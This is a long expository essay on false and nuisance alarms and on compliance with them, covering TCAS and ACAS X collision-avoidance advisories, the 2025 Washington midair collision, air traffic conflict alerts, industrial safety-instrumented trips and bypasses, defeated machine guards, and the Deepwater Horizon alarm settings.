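When aircraft with a climb advisory passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of another aircraft, the average vertical gap was 625 feet if the crew followed the advisory and 297 feet if they did not respond. In one case without a response, the gap was 24 feet. Only two crews in this comparison followed the advisory, so the averages are weak evidence, but a smaller gap without a response is what one would expect.

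### When pilots comply

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* describes a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' association. The pilots reported that 15 per cent of advisories were not followed and that 6 per cent of responses were in the opposite direction. The main reason, given for 45 per cent of the advisories not followed, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. Radar data show a much higher rate of failure to follow advisories, perhaps because pilots who respond late or too gently believe that they have complied.

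Pilots can check an advisory by looking out of the window, but the pilots' association warns that the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered it. Seeing the other aircraft also does not explain all the poor responses. Pilots are more likely to spot traffic at low altitude, where aircraft close more slowly, yet Michalski and Drozdowski found that crews often failed to follow climb and descend advisories above 29,000 feet too.

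Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, used a much larger set of US radar data to find out when pilots comply. They took 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advisory calls for 1,500 feet per minute. They used software to search for the features of an encounter that best predicted compliance. The result was a Bayesian network, a diagram with a point for each feature and arrows between features that depend on one another.

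Five features predicted compliance directly: whether the advisory reversed the current climb or descent, whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways, whether the instruction was to climb or descend, how far apart the aircraft were, and how fast the aircraft was already climbing or descending.

| Encounters | Pilots who complied |
|---|---|
| All climb and descend advisories | 56% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 45% |
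| Other encounters | 62% |
| Advisory reverses the current climb or descent | 29% |
| Reversal on a parallel approach | 7% |

A pilot who follows a climb advisory on a parallel approach usually has to abandon the landing. TCAS tends to alert needlessly on these approaches, and pilots often have the neighbouring aircraft in sight. Of the advisories that pilots did not follow on parallel approaches, 92 per cent were climb advisories.

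The definition of compliance inflates some of the compliance rates. The highest rate in the model, 99.98 per cent, was for descend advisories on close parallel approaches to aircraft already descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute. These pilots were already meeting the 400-foot standard when the advisory came, so they could comply without doing anything. Part of the difference between climb and descend advisories therefore arises because landing aircraft are already descending.

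Londner and Moss then simulated nearly four million encounters to see how this pattern affects safety. They compared their model with one in which every pilot had a 66 per cent chance of complying, the average in their own model. The estimated risk of a near-collision was 21 per cent higher with their model when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11 per cent higher when only one did. Compliance tended to be lower in the encounters where it would have helped most. This finding calls for some caution because many of the real encounters behind the lowest rates were probably safe ones in which the pilots could see each other, whereas the simulated encounters would have ended in near-collisions.

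### Are needless advisories to blame?

None of these studies shows that needless advisories cause pilots to disregard necessary ones. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots did not comply, and they recommend separate research. Londner and Moss had no record of whether the pilots could see the other aircraft or what controllers had told them. Neither study compared pilots who had experienced many needless advisories with those who had experienced few.

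Some of the evidence fits the cry-wolf explanation. Compliance is low on parallel approaches, where advisories are often needless. In the United States, business jets receive more advisories per flight hour than airliners, mostly because they fly more among visual traffic. In Europe, business crews followed 40 per cent of advisories, compared with 59 per cent for airline crews. But business crews may also have different training and procedures, and because European controllers rarely use 500-foot separation, business crews there may receive needless advisories at a different rate than those in the United States.

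Level off advisories often go to aircraft that controllers have correctly separated, yet pilots follow them about twice as often as climb and descend advisories. If pilots ignored the kinds of advisory that are usually unnecessary, they should follow level off advisories least often. Pilots may follow them more often because they were about to level off anyway. In that case, the inconvenience and surprise of other advisories could explain much of the difference in compliance, without any loss of trust.

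Individual pilots in Europe also have little chance to learn from experience that advisories are unreliable. In *What's going on up there?*, an earlier article on the same radar study, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) calculated that an advisory occurred once every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would encounter one about every nine years. Such a pilot could still have picked up a low opinion of TCAS from colleagues, but would not have had the repeated exposure that students had in the laboratory. Lack of practice is at least as plausible an explanation as distrust for a slow or weak response.

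Needless advisories do lead to one kind of bypass. Pilots can switch TCAS to a mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories, and they sometimes do this briefly on parallel approaches to avoid unwanted instructions about an aircraft they can see. This also removes resolution advisories about every other aircraft. Excluding periods below 10,000 feet or shorter than five minutes, Michalski and Drozdowski found this mode in use on 696 of 122,068 airline flights over 14 days. They attribute most of these cases to crews selecting the wrong mode and some to technical faults. Because of these exclusions, it is unknown how often crews deliberately bypass the system on approach.

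Better flying and control procedures can remove some needless advisories without changing TCAS. A crew that slows its climb before reaching the assigned altitude is less likely to trigger an advisory, because the straight-line projection of its path stays farther from the aircraft above. The controllers' association therefore advises its members not to require pilots to maintain a high climb rate all the way to that altitude unless necessary.

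### Putting a price on alerts

The other remedy is to change how the system decides when to alert. TCAS uses a large set of hand-written rules, which are hard to revise. The small changes in its latest version, 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate. In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its developers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then calculates the best advisory for every situation in the model.

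The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices under uncertainty. At each step the encounter is in some state s, which includes the aircraft's relative positions and speeds and the current advisory. The system chooses an action a, such as staying silent or issuing a climb advisory. The model gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that this will lead to a new state s′, and a cost C(s, a) for the choice. The lowest expected cost from state s onwards, J(s), satisfies

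J(s) = minimum over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

The sum covers every state that could come next. The computer solves this equation by dynamic programming, working backward one step at a time from later states to earlier ones. It stores the results in a table, and the aircraft looks up the advisory once a second. Because the exact state is never certain, the lookup takes into account a set of possible states, each weighted by its probability.

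The cost function assigns a very high penalty to a near-collision, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It also penalizes issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a near-collision and 1 for an advisory. An advisory is then worth issuing only if it reduces the chance of a near-collision by more than 1 in 10,000. This is the same comparison used earlier to set the alarm threshold.

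The process also takes into account the value of waiting. Suppose that the other aircraft has a 90 per cent chance of levelling off in the next few seconds, and that an advisory after that would still work. If alerting now carries a penalty of 1, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.1, because there is only a 10 per cent chance that the system will still need to alert. As the aircraft get closer, a late advisory becomes less effective and the expected penalty for waiting rises, until alerting has the lower penalty. A system that compares the two at every step can often avoid a needless alert without missing the chance to prevent a collision.

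Like the earlier threshold formula, this cost function leaves out any effect of needless alarms on later responses. The developers can account for such an effect only by setting a higher penalty for every alert.

### Nine rounds of tuning

Holland and colleagues spent 15 months adjusting these costs. After each round they simulated millions of encounters to measure safety. They also replayed more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters from 21 busy US terminal areas to see how often the new logic would alert. They compared the results with those of TCAS, found undesirable behaviour and changed the costs again.

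All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS in simulation, but the first would have been hard for pilots to trust. It reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. It also issued 54 per cent more advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude, which pilots are reluctant to obey because it means flying towards the threat. The first three versions gave fewer alerts overall but more of the disruptive climb and descend advisories.

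The developers raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. They also raised the penalty for reversals and ruled out a second reversal by giving it an infinite penalty. The final version was safer than TCAS and less disruptive. The standard measure of safety is the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

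| Simulated result | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |
| Part due to near-collisions that the system caused | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Part due to near-collisions that it failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% |

Disruptive alerts fell by 28 per cent. The paper puts the fall in all alerts at 59 per cent in the abstract and 50 per cent in the results section. Alerts in encounters with 500-foot separation fell by 67 per cent, and in the head-on example ACAS X issues none when the two level aircraft are 500 feet apart. The new logic thus drops the reminder that the designers of TCAS deliberately included, but simulated near-collisions still fell.

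ACAS X achieved these gains by making better use of the same transponder data as TCAS. It allowed for uncertainty and waited when it was safe to. As with the terrain map, this reduced both misses and false alarms. ACAS X did slightly worse on one measure, strengthening its advisories 6 per cent more often because it starts with the mildest one that should work. With TCAS, European crews failed to respond correctly to more than half of the roughly 30 strengthened or reversed advisories, though that count used the original, stricter method.

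The risk ratios also assume that pilots respond in the standard way. Suppose that only one aircraft has the system, and that its crew follows 60 per cent of advisories and ignores the rest. If ignoring an advisory leaves the full risk, the risk ratio is 0.6 × 3.60% + 40%, or about 42 per cent, for TCAS and about 41 per cent for ACAS X. The crew's behaviour matters far more than the choice of logic here, since raising compliance from 60 to about 61.3 per cent would improve safety as much as replacing TCAS with ACAS X. This is a rough calculation, because a weak response still helps and a crew that ignores an advisory may be avoiding the other aircraft by eye. But it suggests that if fewer needless alerts do improve compliance, that effect could improve safety more than any benefit the simulations measured.

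### ACAS X in service

International standards for ACAS X took effect in November 2022. They cover ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners, and ACAS Xo. According to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*, ACAS Xo adds modes that prevent unwanted alerts on parallel approaches or when pilots are keeping visual separation. The crew applies a mode to a particular aircraft and keeps normal protection against all others, which gives up much less protection than switching off resolution advisories altogether. Researchers have also applied formal verification, a form of mathematical proof, to the logic of ACAS X.

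The European Union changed its rules in February 2025 to let airliners carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1. FlightGlobal describes this as the first major change to European collision avoidance requirements since version 7.1 became compulsory in 2015. The rules were also changed because TCAS would generate too many unnecessary alerts in airspace where aircraft fly closer together. The ATM Master Plan's *Enhanced Airborne Collision Avoidance for Commercial Air Transport normal operations*, part of Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management, set targets of the end of 2025 for initial operation and the end of 2035 for full operation.

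The 2022 edition of EUROCONTROL's radar study still appears to be the most recent survey of pilot compliance across European airspace, and it assumed that every aircraft had TCAS version 7.1. IATA, the airlines' association, planned to add the corrected compliance measure to its shared flight-data system in 2025 so that airlines could use the results in training. Comparing TCAS and ACAS Xa crews on that measure would directly test whether pilots follow a larger share of advisories when fewer are needless.

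## The 2025 midair collision in Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet, flight 5342, was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was flying a charted route that followed the river and crossed beneath the approach to that runway. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

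The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, a summary of the investigation, identifies the probable cause as mainly route design and oversight, and lists the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor. The FAA had placed the helicopter route close to the approach path, had failed to review it regularly and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the collision risk. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot takes responsibility for seeing another aircraft and keeping clear of it. The helicopter crew had agreed to do this, but they were probably looking at the wrong aircraft.

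Two systems detected the conflict in the last half minute. The jet's TCAS gave the pilots no instruction because of a limit meant partly to prevent nuisance alerts. The control tower's system sounded an alert, but the same alert had already sounded several times that evening.

### A warning without an instruction

TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", about 19 seconds before impact, when the aircraft were a nautical mile apart. No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS II inhibits these below 900 feet above the ground during descent and the jet was already at about 450 feet. In *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony that includes the investigators' full analysis, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) describes the limit as a compromise. The designers wanted as much effective alerting as the technology of the time allowed, with few of the needless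 advisories that TCAS often gives when pilots are keeping visual separation.

Without a resolution advisory, the crew could do little. The NTSB's *Human Performance Operations Presentation* (2026) notes that under FAA guidance, which the airline had adopted, pilots should look for the traffic but must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The captain was turning the jet towards the runway when the advisory came. For the next nine seconds, the helicopter's lights were probably indistinguishable from the city lights behind them. The pilots may also have heard the controller ask the helicopter crew, a second before the advisory, whether they had the jet in sight, which would have suggested that somebody else was dealing with the problem. The pilots did not discuss the advisory, and they pulled back on the controls about a second before impact.

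The jet's crew therefore did not disregard an instruction to climb. Long before the flight, the designers had chosen not to provide such instructions at low altitudes, and many of the airline's pilots did not know the cutoff height.

### How low should advisories go?

The investigators simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS for airliners. As currently designed, ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier, but it would not have given a resolution advisory, because it inhibits them at the same low altitudes as TCAS. When the investigators modified it to allow resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90 per cent.

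This shows how much the limit mattered in one encounter, assuming the crew would have obeyed. The NTSB thinks they probably would have, because the airline trained its pilots to follow resolution advisories even against a controller's instructions. In the US radar data, however, pilots complied with only 56 per cent of climb and descend advisories. The simulation does not estimate how many needless advisories other crews would receive.

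A lower altitude limit for TCAS resolution advisories could have produced many more of them near this airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month, and none of these encounters ended in a collision. Over a partly overlapping period, TCAS issued only about 15 resolution advisories a month within ten nautical miles of the airport. If a lower limit had turned one in ten of the close encounters into a new advisory, the total would have more than tripled. One in ten is only an illustration, and the number of encounters has probably fallen since March 2025, when the FAA removed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport. But the example shows why designers cannot choose the limit from the accident alone.

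ACAS Xa might make a lower limit more tolerable. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final accident report, cites general FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20 per cent and reduced alerts by 65 per cent. Those figures come from simulations with the existing limits. No airline had yet put ACAS Xa into operation when the NTSB adopted the report in January 2026.

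NASA researchers asked pilots what they thought of a lower limit. Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, describe five online sessions with 12 airline and business jet pilots, each lasting about four hours. The pilots worked through 11 scenarios that compared the current inhibit altitudes with proposed ones:

| | Current limit | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 900 feet | 500 feet |
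| Departure | 1,100 feet | 400 feet |

All 12 favoured lowering the limits, as long as nuisance advisories did not increase drastically. They said that needless advisories would add to their workload and reduce their trust in the system, and that losing this trust would be "a disaster". They were less worried about the workload of responding to a genuine threat just before landing. Some also pointed out that if an aircraft descends through the current limit while a resolution advisory is active, the advisory disappears, which can give the impression that the danger has passed.

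These answers are weak evidence about how pilots would behave. Rorie and Sadler recruited whoever was available and presented the sessions as a response to the Washington accident, which made the pilots especially aware of the benefits of low-altitude advisories. Every scenario involved a genuine threat, so nobody experienced the nuisance advisories on which their approval depended. The pilots watched simple diagrams instead of flying a simulator, and some may have been reluctant to disagree in front of the others. All of them said they would have followed every resolution advisory, but radar data show that pilots on real flights follow them far less consistently.

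The proposed 500-foot limit would probably not have helped flight 5342 either. The jet descended about 170 feet in the last 19 seconds. At that rate, it would have been at roughly 520 feet when ACAS Xa gave its earlier traffic advisory. In NASA's example of the proposed limit, the resolution advisory comes ten seconds after the traffic advisory, and by then the jet would have been well below 500 feet. A limit of 300 feet would have allowed the resolution advisory, but only three of the 11 pilots who suggested a height for approaches chose 300 feet or lower, while seven chose 500. Most of the pilots wanted to keep enough time and room to manoeuvre.

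Better traffic advisories could help without any change to the limit. The NTSB simulated a display that uses ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The display would have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, with the words "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", and a second at 35 seconds. The pilots would have known where to look and had three times as long to look. Such alerts could become a nuisance too, but glancing outside after a needless alert is less disruptive than abandoning a landing for a needless climb.

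### The alert in the control tower

The tower's conflict alert system uses radar data to warn controllers when two aircraft may come too close. It runs three algorithms, each of which detects a different kind of conflict. Each triggers the same sound and the same flashing "CA" on the radar display, with the aircraft listed in red, so controllers have to judge for themselves how serious the conflict is.

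In the 30 minutes before the accident, the alert was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. One alert can last through several transmissions, so there were fewer than 18 separate alerts. Radar replays show five alerts in the final 18 minutes. Controllers at the airport told investigators that they often received alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, and that an alert could continue after they had dealt with the conflict.

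The controller contacted the helicopter about six seconds after the final alert began, having first finished an exchange with another helicopter. He may not have been responding to the alert, because he recalled noticing the conflict while scanning. Either way, six seconds is quick compared with the results of a 2021 study that Homendy cites, in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events.

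The controller's instructions were a bigger problem than the delay. He asked whether the helicopter crew had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. The crew missed most of that instruction because one of them pressed a microphone switch at the same moment. FAA procedures called for a safety alert to both aircraft, giving each crew the other aircraft's position and an immediate instruction such as a turn or climb. The NTSB concluded that a standard alert to either crew could have let them avoid the collision.

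The NTSB mainly blames workload and expectation for this response. The controller was handling helicopters and airliners, with 12 aircraft on his frequencies, and asking a question took less thought than issuing a full safety alert. The helicopter crew had also told him that they could see the jet. Past nuisance alerts may have encouraged him to check first, because many alerts between aircraft keeping visual separation had presumably ended harmlessly. But workload and the crew's assurance are enough to explain what he did.

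### How many conflict alerts are needless?

The NTSB's estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts are nuisances comes from an FAA study. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said before and after them. The alerts came from en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports.

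| | En route | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts examined | 231 | 376 |
| No response from the controller | 62% | 44% |
| Estimated share needless, at most | 87% | 81% |

No operational error, such as a loss of the required separation, followed any of the unanswered alerts, so the researchers counted them as nuisances. Many involved military or training flights whose movements the controllers had arranged beforehand. When controllers responded, they had done so before the alert began for 67 per cent of the aircraft. The highest estimates appear to come from adding these early responses to the unanswered alerts. For en route centres, 62 per cent of alerts went unanswered, and adding 67 per cent of the remaining 38 per cent gives a total of about 87 per cent.

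The researchers describe the added alerts as redundant or unnecessary but "not entirely nuisances". *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), by the same team, gives only the lower estimates, 62 and 44 per cent. These are probably the better figures for judging a cry-wolf effect, because an alert about a conflict the controller has already spotted adds no information but does show that the system can recognise a real problem.

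The study also did not measure whether nuisance alerts made controllers respond badly. The researchers inferred that risk from work in other fields. When controllers gave an advisory or instruction after an alert, they typically waited more than a minute, but the researchers thought the controllers were watching to see how the situation developed.

### A search for the cry-wolf effect

Christopher Wickens had found in the laboratory that false alarms reduced student pilots' compliance. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested for the same effect among working controllers, using radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five en route facilities. Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts had no more unanswered alerts or late responses, which suggests that false alerts had not taught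 controllers to ignore true ones. These facilities had no more losses of separation either. Controllers often acted before the alert, as they had in the FAA study.

This is the most direct evidence, and it counts against a strong cry-wolf effect in en route control. Controllers can check an alert by looking at the radar display, and in laboratory experiments easy checking greatly reduced the effect. They also watch for conflicts themselves, so they depend less on the alert than a nurse outside a patient's room depends on a monitor. But a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a modest effect, and busier or better-staffed facilities may differ in other ways. The comparison is also weak evidence about towers, where controllers divide their attention between the radar display and the view outside.

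Alerts can be much less reliable than those Wickens and colleagues studied. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from upper airspace in West Africa over 11 months and judged 313 false. A controller has far less reason to check each alert when only two in 315 are true than when about half are.

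Accident investigations also give some reason for concern. In 2006 the NTSB asked the FAA to redesign its conflict and low-altitude alerts after 11 investigations in which controllers had missed an alert or failed to act properly on it. Like the hospital death reports, these cases do not show how often controllers make such errors or whether earlier nuisance alerts caused them.

### Changes since the accident

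In January 2026 the NTSB recommended that the FAA make conflict alerts reflect the severity of the conflict. Allendoerfer and colleagues had proposed much the same in 2007. In their example, a distant conflict would produce only slowly flashing red letters, a nearer one would add a slow, low tone, and an imminent one would trigger a fast, high tone. Controllers would still receive the early warnings, but they would hear the fast, high tone rarely enough for it to stand out.

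The NTSB also asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing airliners and to evaluate lower inhibit altitudes for ACAS Xa. If the evaluation finds the lower limits safe, the NTSB wants the FAA to require airlines to adopt them. Evaluating the limits first makes the change depend on the rate of nuisance alerts as well as on the Washington simulation.

The ALERT Act, a House bill, addressed both subjects. As introduced, it would require the FAA to complete the evaluation and a rulemaking committee to consider the results. It would also set up a task force to plan improvements to conflict alerts. The NTSB compared the bill with its own recommendations and objected that neither provision fully did what it had asked. On 26 February, the NTSB (2026) told House leaders that it could not support the bill in that form, mainly because the bill did not require ADS-B In on all aircraft in the busiest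 airspace. A competing bill, the ROTOR Act, would require this.

Technical work on inhibit altitudes had begun by March 2026, when Rorie and Sadler presented their results to a group at RTCA, the standards body, that was considering lower limits. They proposed simulator trials if the group decided to recommend a change. The pilots had asked for further study of nuisance advisories, including those triggered by aircraft at a safe and proper distance.

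## Spurious trips and bypassed protection in industrial plants

A conflict alert leaves the decision to a controller, but refineries, chemical plants and power stations rely on safety instrumented systems that act by themselves, because a vessel may often burst before anyone has worked out which alarm matters. A sensor measures a condition such as the pressure in a vessel, and a logic solver, usually a dedicated computer, compares the reading with a trip point. If the pressure exceeds the trip point, the logic solver closes a valve or stops a pump.

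A plant's safety system can fail to trip when the danger is real, or it can trip when nothing is wrong. Designers often make dangerous failures rarer by choosing a valve that needs power to stay open, so that it closes if the power fails. However, the valve will also close if a wire comes loose while the plant is running normally.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems, classes a spurious trip as a "safe failure" because the plant normally ends up in a safe state. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand explain why engineers should still worry about these trips. Stopping and restarting a plant stresses its components, and hazardous events are more likely during start-up. The trip itself can also be dangerous, as when a valve closes on the outlet of a separator while oil and gas are still flowing in. Repeated trips can also make operators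 lose confidence in the system.

### Voting among sensors

Designers can reduce both missed trips and spurious trips by installing several sensors and combining their signals by vote. A k-out-of-n system trips when at least k of its n sensors signal a trip. It can still trip when up to n − k sensors are dead, and it ignores up to k − 1 false signals. Those two margins add up to n − 1, so with a fixed number of sensors, designers must trade misses against false alarms, just as they do when setting a threshold.

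Some sensor failures stay hidden until somebody tests the sensor. Let h be the yearly rate of hidden failures and T the time between tests in years. The probability that a sensor has failed by time t after a test is about ht, which averages hT/2 over the interval. This average is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does nothing when it should act. A one-out-of-two system fails only if both sensors have failed, which has a probability of (ht)² at time t and averages (hT)²/3.

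Let f be the yearly rate at which a sensor falsely calls for a trip, and m the average repair time in years. In a one-out-of-two system either sensor can trip the plant, so the rate of spurious trips is 2f. Where two sensors must agree, the second has to fail while the first is still awaiting repair. That gives the following approximations for the sensors alone:

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips per year |
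|---|---|---|
| One out of one | hT/2 | f |
| One out of two | (hT)²/3 | 2f |
| Two out of two | hT | 2f²m |
| Two out of three | (hT)² | 6f²m |

Suppose each sensor has a hidden failure once in 50 years and gives a false signal once in 10 years. Technicians test it every year and repair it in about nine hours, or a thousandth of a year. The last two columns below show what happens if one failure in ten affects all the sensors at once.

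| Voting | Failure on demand, independent sensors | Spurious trips per year, independent sensors | Failure on demand, some shared failures | Spurious trips per year, some shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.1 |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.2 | 0.0011 | 0.19 |
| Two out of two | 0.020 | 0.00002 | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.00006 | 0.0013 | 0.01 |

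With independent sensors, replacing a single sensor with one-out-of-two voting makes a failure on demand 75 times less likely but doubles spurious trips to one every five years. Two-out-of-two voting nearly eliminates spurious trips but is twice as likely as a single sensor to fail on demand. Two-out-of-three voting is 25 times less likely than a single sensor to fail on demand, and its calculated rate of spurious trips is one in about 17,000 years.

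The figure of 17,000 years is not credible because the simple formulas leave out common-cause failure, in which one fault, such as a technician's calibration error or a blocked pipe that feeds all the sensors, disables them together. Even if common causes account for only a tenth of failures, two-out-of-three voting gives a spurious trip about once a century. That is still a tenth as often as with a single sensor, and the probability of failure on demand is only about a fifth higher than with one-out-of-two voting.

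Voting also does little to prevent trips caused by false demands that every sensor picks up. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a fire detection system that responds to the flame from welding. The flame is real and the detectors are working, so adding another detector of the same kind will not help.

### Permitted bypasses

Maintenance staff need some bypasses. A technician who tests a pressure sensor on a running plant must first stop the test from tripping the plant. The crudest method is a jumper, a wire clipped across two terminals so that the logic solver receives a healthy signal whatever the sensor does. A maintenance override does the same through a switch or a software command, and the control room can have a display that shows when it is active. Some trips also need an override at start-up. A pump that trips on low flow could not start without one, because the flow begins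 at zero.

IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, lets a plant run with a safety function bypassed only if other measures make up for the lost protection. The company has to control who can apply a bypass, make sure operators know about it, limit how long it may last and record it in a log. The standard also requires companies to estimate the rate of spurious trips when they choose a design, but according to Lundteigen and Rausand it does not specify how the estimate should affect the choice.

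The time limit matters because even a short bypass can add substantial risk. In the example above, a single-sensor system fails on demand 1 per cent of the time. Bypassing it for just under four days a year doubles that figure, and a jumper that somebody forgets for a month raises it to about 9 per cent. With two-out-of-three voting, the effect of bypassing one sensor depends on how the logic solver counts the missing vote. If it counts the sensor as reading normal, the other two must both call for a trip, and the probability of failure on demand rises fiftyfold if the sensors are independent. If it counts the sensor as calling for a trip, the plant keeps its protection, but a false signal from either of the other two will shut it down.

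EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA 18.2, an American standard, cover alarms that only inform the operator. Under both, about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator over the long run. Under ISA 18.2, the most an operator can manage is about two every ten minutes, or 300 a day. A nurse looking after two beds in San Francisco's intensive care units would have exceeded that limit. ISA 18.2 also allows shelving, in which an operator silences a nuisance alarm for a set time.

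These limits concern operators' workload, so a plant could meet them even if all its alarms were false. At a DuPont plant in Belle, West Virginia, methyl chloride leaked for five days after staff ignored an alarm they knew as a nuisance, according to the consultancy exida. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, recommended that DuPont audit the causes of nuisance alarms at all its plants. exida found that nuisance alarms were a cause of more than half of the incidents it had analysed. But it sells alarm management services and does not say how it chose those incidents.

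### Defeated machine guards

Factory workers often bypass protection that is working properly. Many machines have an interlocked guard, a cover with a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens the cover. A worker can defeat the guard by removing the switch or by plugging into it a spare of the part that normally moves with the cover.

*Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) summarises a study in which the German accident insurers surveyed 940 people, most of them inspectors or safety engineers, about metalworking firms. Respondents estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14 per cent of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23 per cent. These figures are opinions, and safety engineers employed by the firms put the total somewhat lower, at just under a third.

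Inspectors also examined 202 cases on site and asked the operators what they gained. According to the full German report from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, about a quarter of the operators mentioned faster work and higher output. Others wanted to see what the tool was doing. More than 9 per cent said they could not do the work otherwise. Where workers had defeated guards for automatic running or setting up, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the machines offered no safe way to do the job with the guard working.

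Defeating a device took about 12 minutes on average. When workers defeated one for a particular task, they usually left it defeated during automatic running as well. They rated the danger fairly low, at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while the inspectors rated it at 4.2.

The main reasons for bypassing guards in this study were time, convenience and visibility, not false trips. A guard that stops the machine when the cover opens is working as designed, so a more accurate switch would not reduce this bypassing. An operator who has to find a fault inside the machine needs a mode that lets the machine move slowly and safely with the cover open.

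DGUV's newer survey, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, covers 839 respondents from many industries between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent. When asked which tasks this happened for most, 63 per cent named troubleshooting, 52 per cent setting up and 51 per cent repair. The 27.2 per cent figure does not show a fall from the earlier 37 per cent, because the earlier figure referred to protective devices in metalworking, not to machines across industry. The insurers recruited respondents at trade fairs and through social media, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented.

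Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that somebody had defeated a safeguard. Respondents in firms whose managers tolerated the practice estimated that 33 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. They were also about twice as likely to report a resulting accident (37 against 18 per cent). Managers' desire for more output may cause both the tolerance and the accidents, but people in these firms would probably keep defeating safeguards even if spurious trips stopped.

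EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a French news item on the survey, puts injuries from defeated safeguards at about 10,000 a year. The questionnaire alone can't support that figure, because it covered only whether a firm had ever had such an accident or a near miss.

### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

The stated reason for inhibiting the general alarm on Deepwater Horizon was false alarms, but the effect of that setting on the night of the explosion is less clear. A rig's alarm system has to detect gas, warn people and shut down equipment that could ignite the gas, and the evidence differs for each function.

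The detectors were apparently working. According to WBUR's *Worker* (2010), Mike Williams, the rig's electronics technician, testified that the system was still monitoring for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas, and that only its sound and lights were off. His testimony is therefore compatible with the inspection report Transocean offered in reply, which found no gas detectors inhibited.

Fox News' *Rig Worker* reports that the general alarm did not sound automatically and that workers had to raise the alarm over the loudspeakers. This fits gCaptain's account that the alarm still sounded on the bridge. According to exida, ten minutes passed between the detectors' alarms and the evacuation signal. Williams believed that a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion.

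The third function, shutdown, is the most disputed. An anonymous contributor to a gCaptain forum thread, *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'*, claimed to have worked on the rig and set off its emergency shutdowns many times, and said the shutdowns still worked when the general alarm was inhibited. The US Coast Guard's official 2011 report, however, listed the bypassing of gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems among the failings of Transocean and the crew. An anonymous recollection of days other than the day of the accident is weak evidence against that finding, though both could be right if different parts of the system had different settings.

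exida suggests that an automatic horn might have reduced the loss of life. That is possible, but most of the 11 men who died were working on or near the drill floor. An alarm meant to wake sleepers would have saved them only if it had persuaded them to leave in time.

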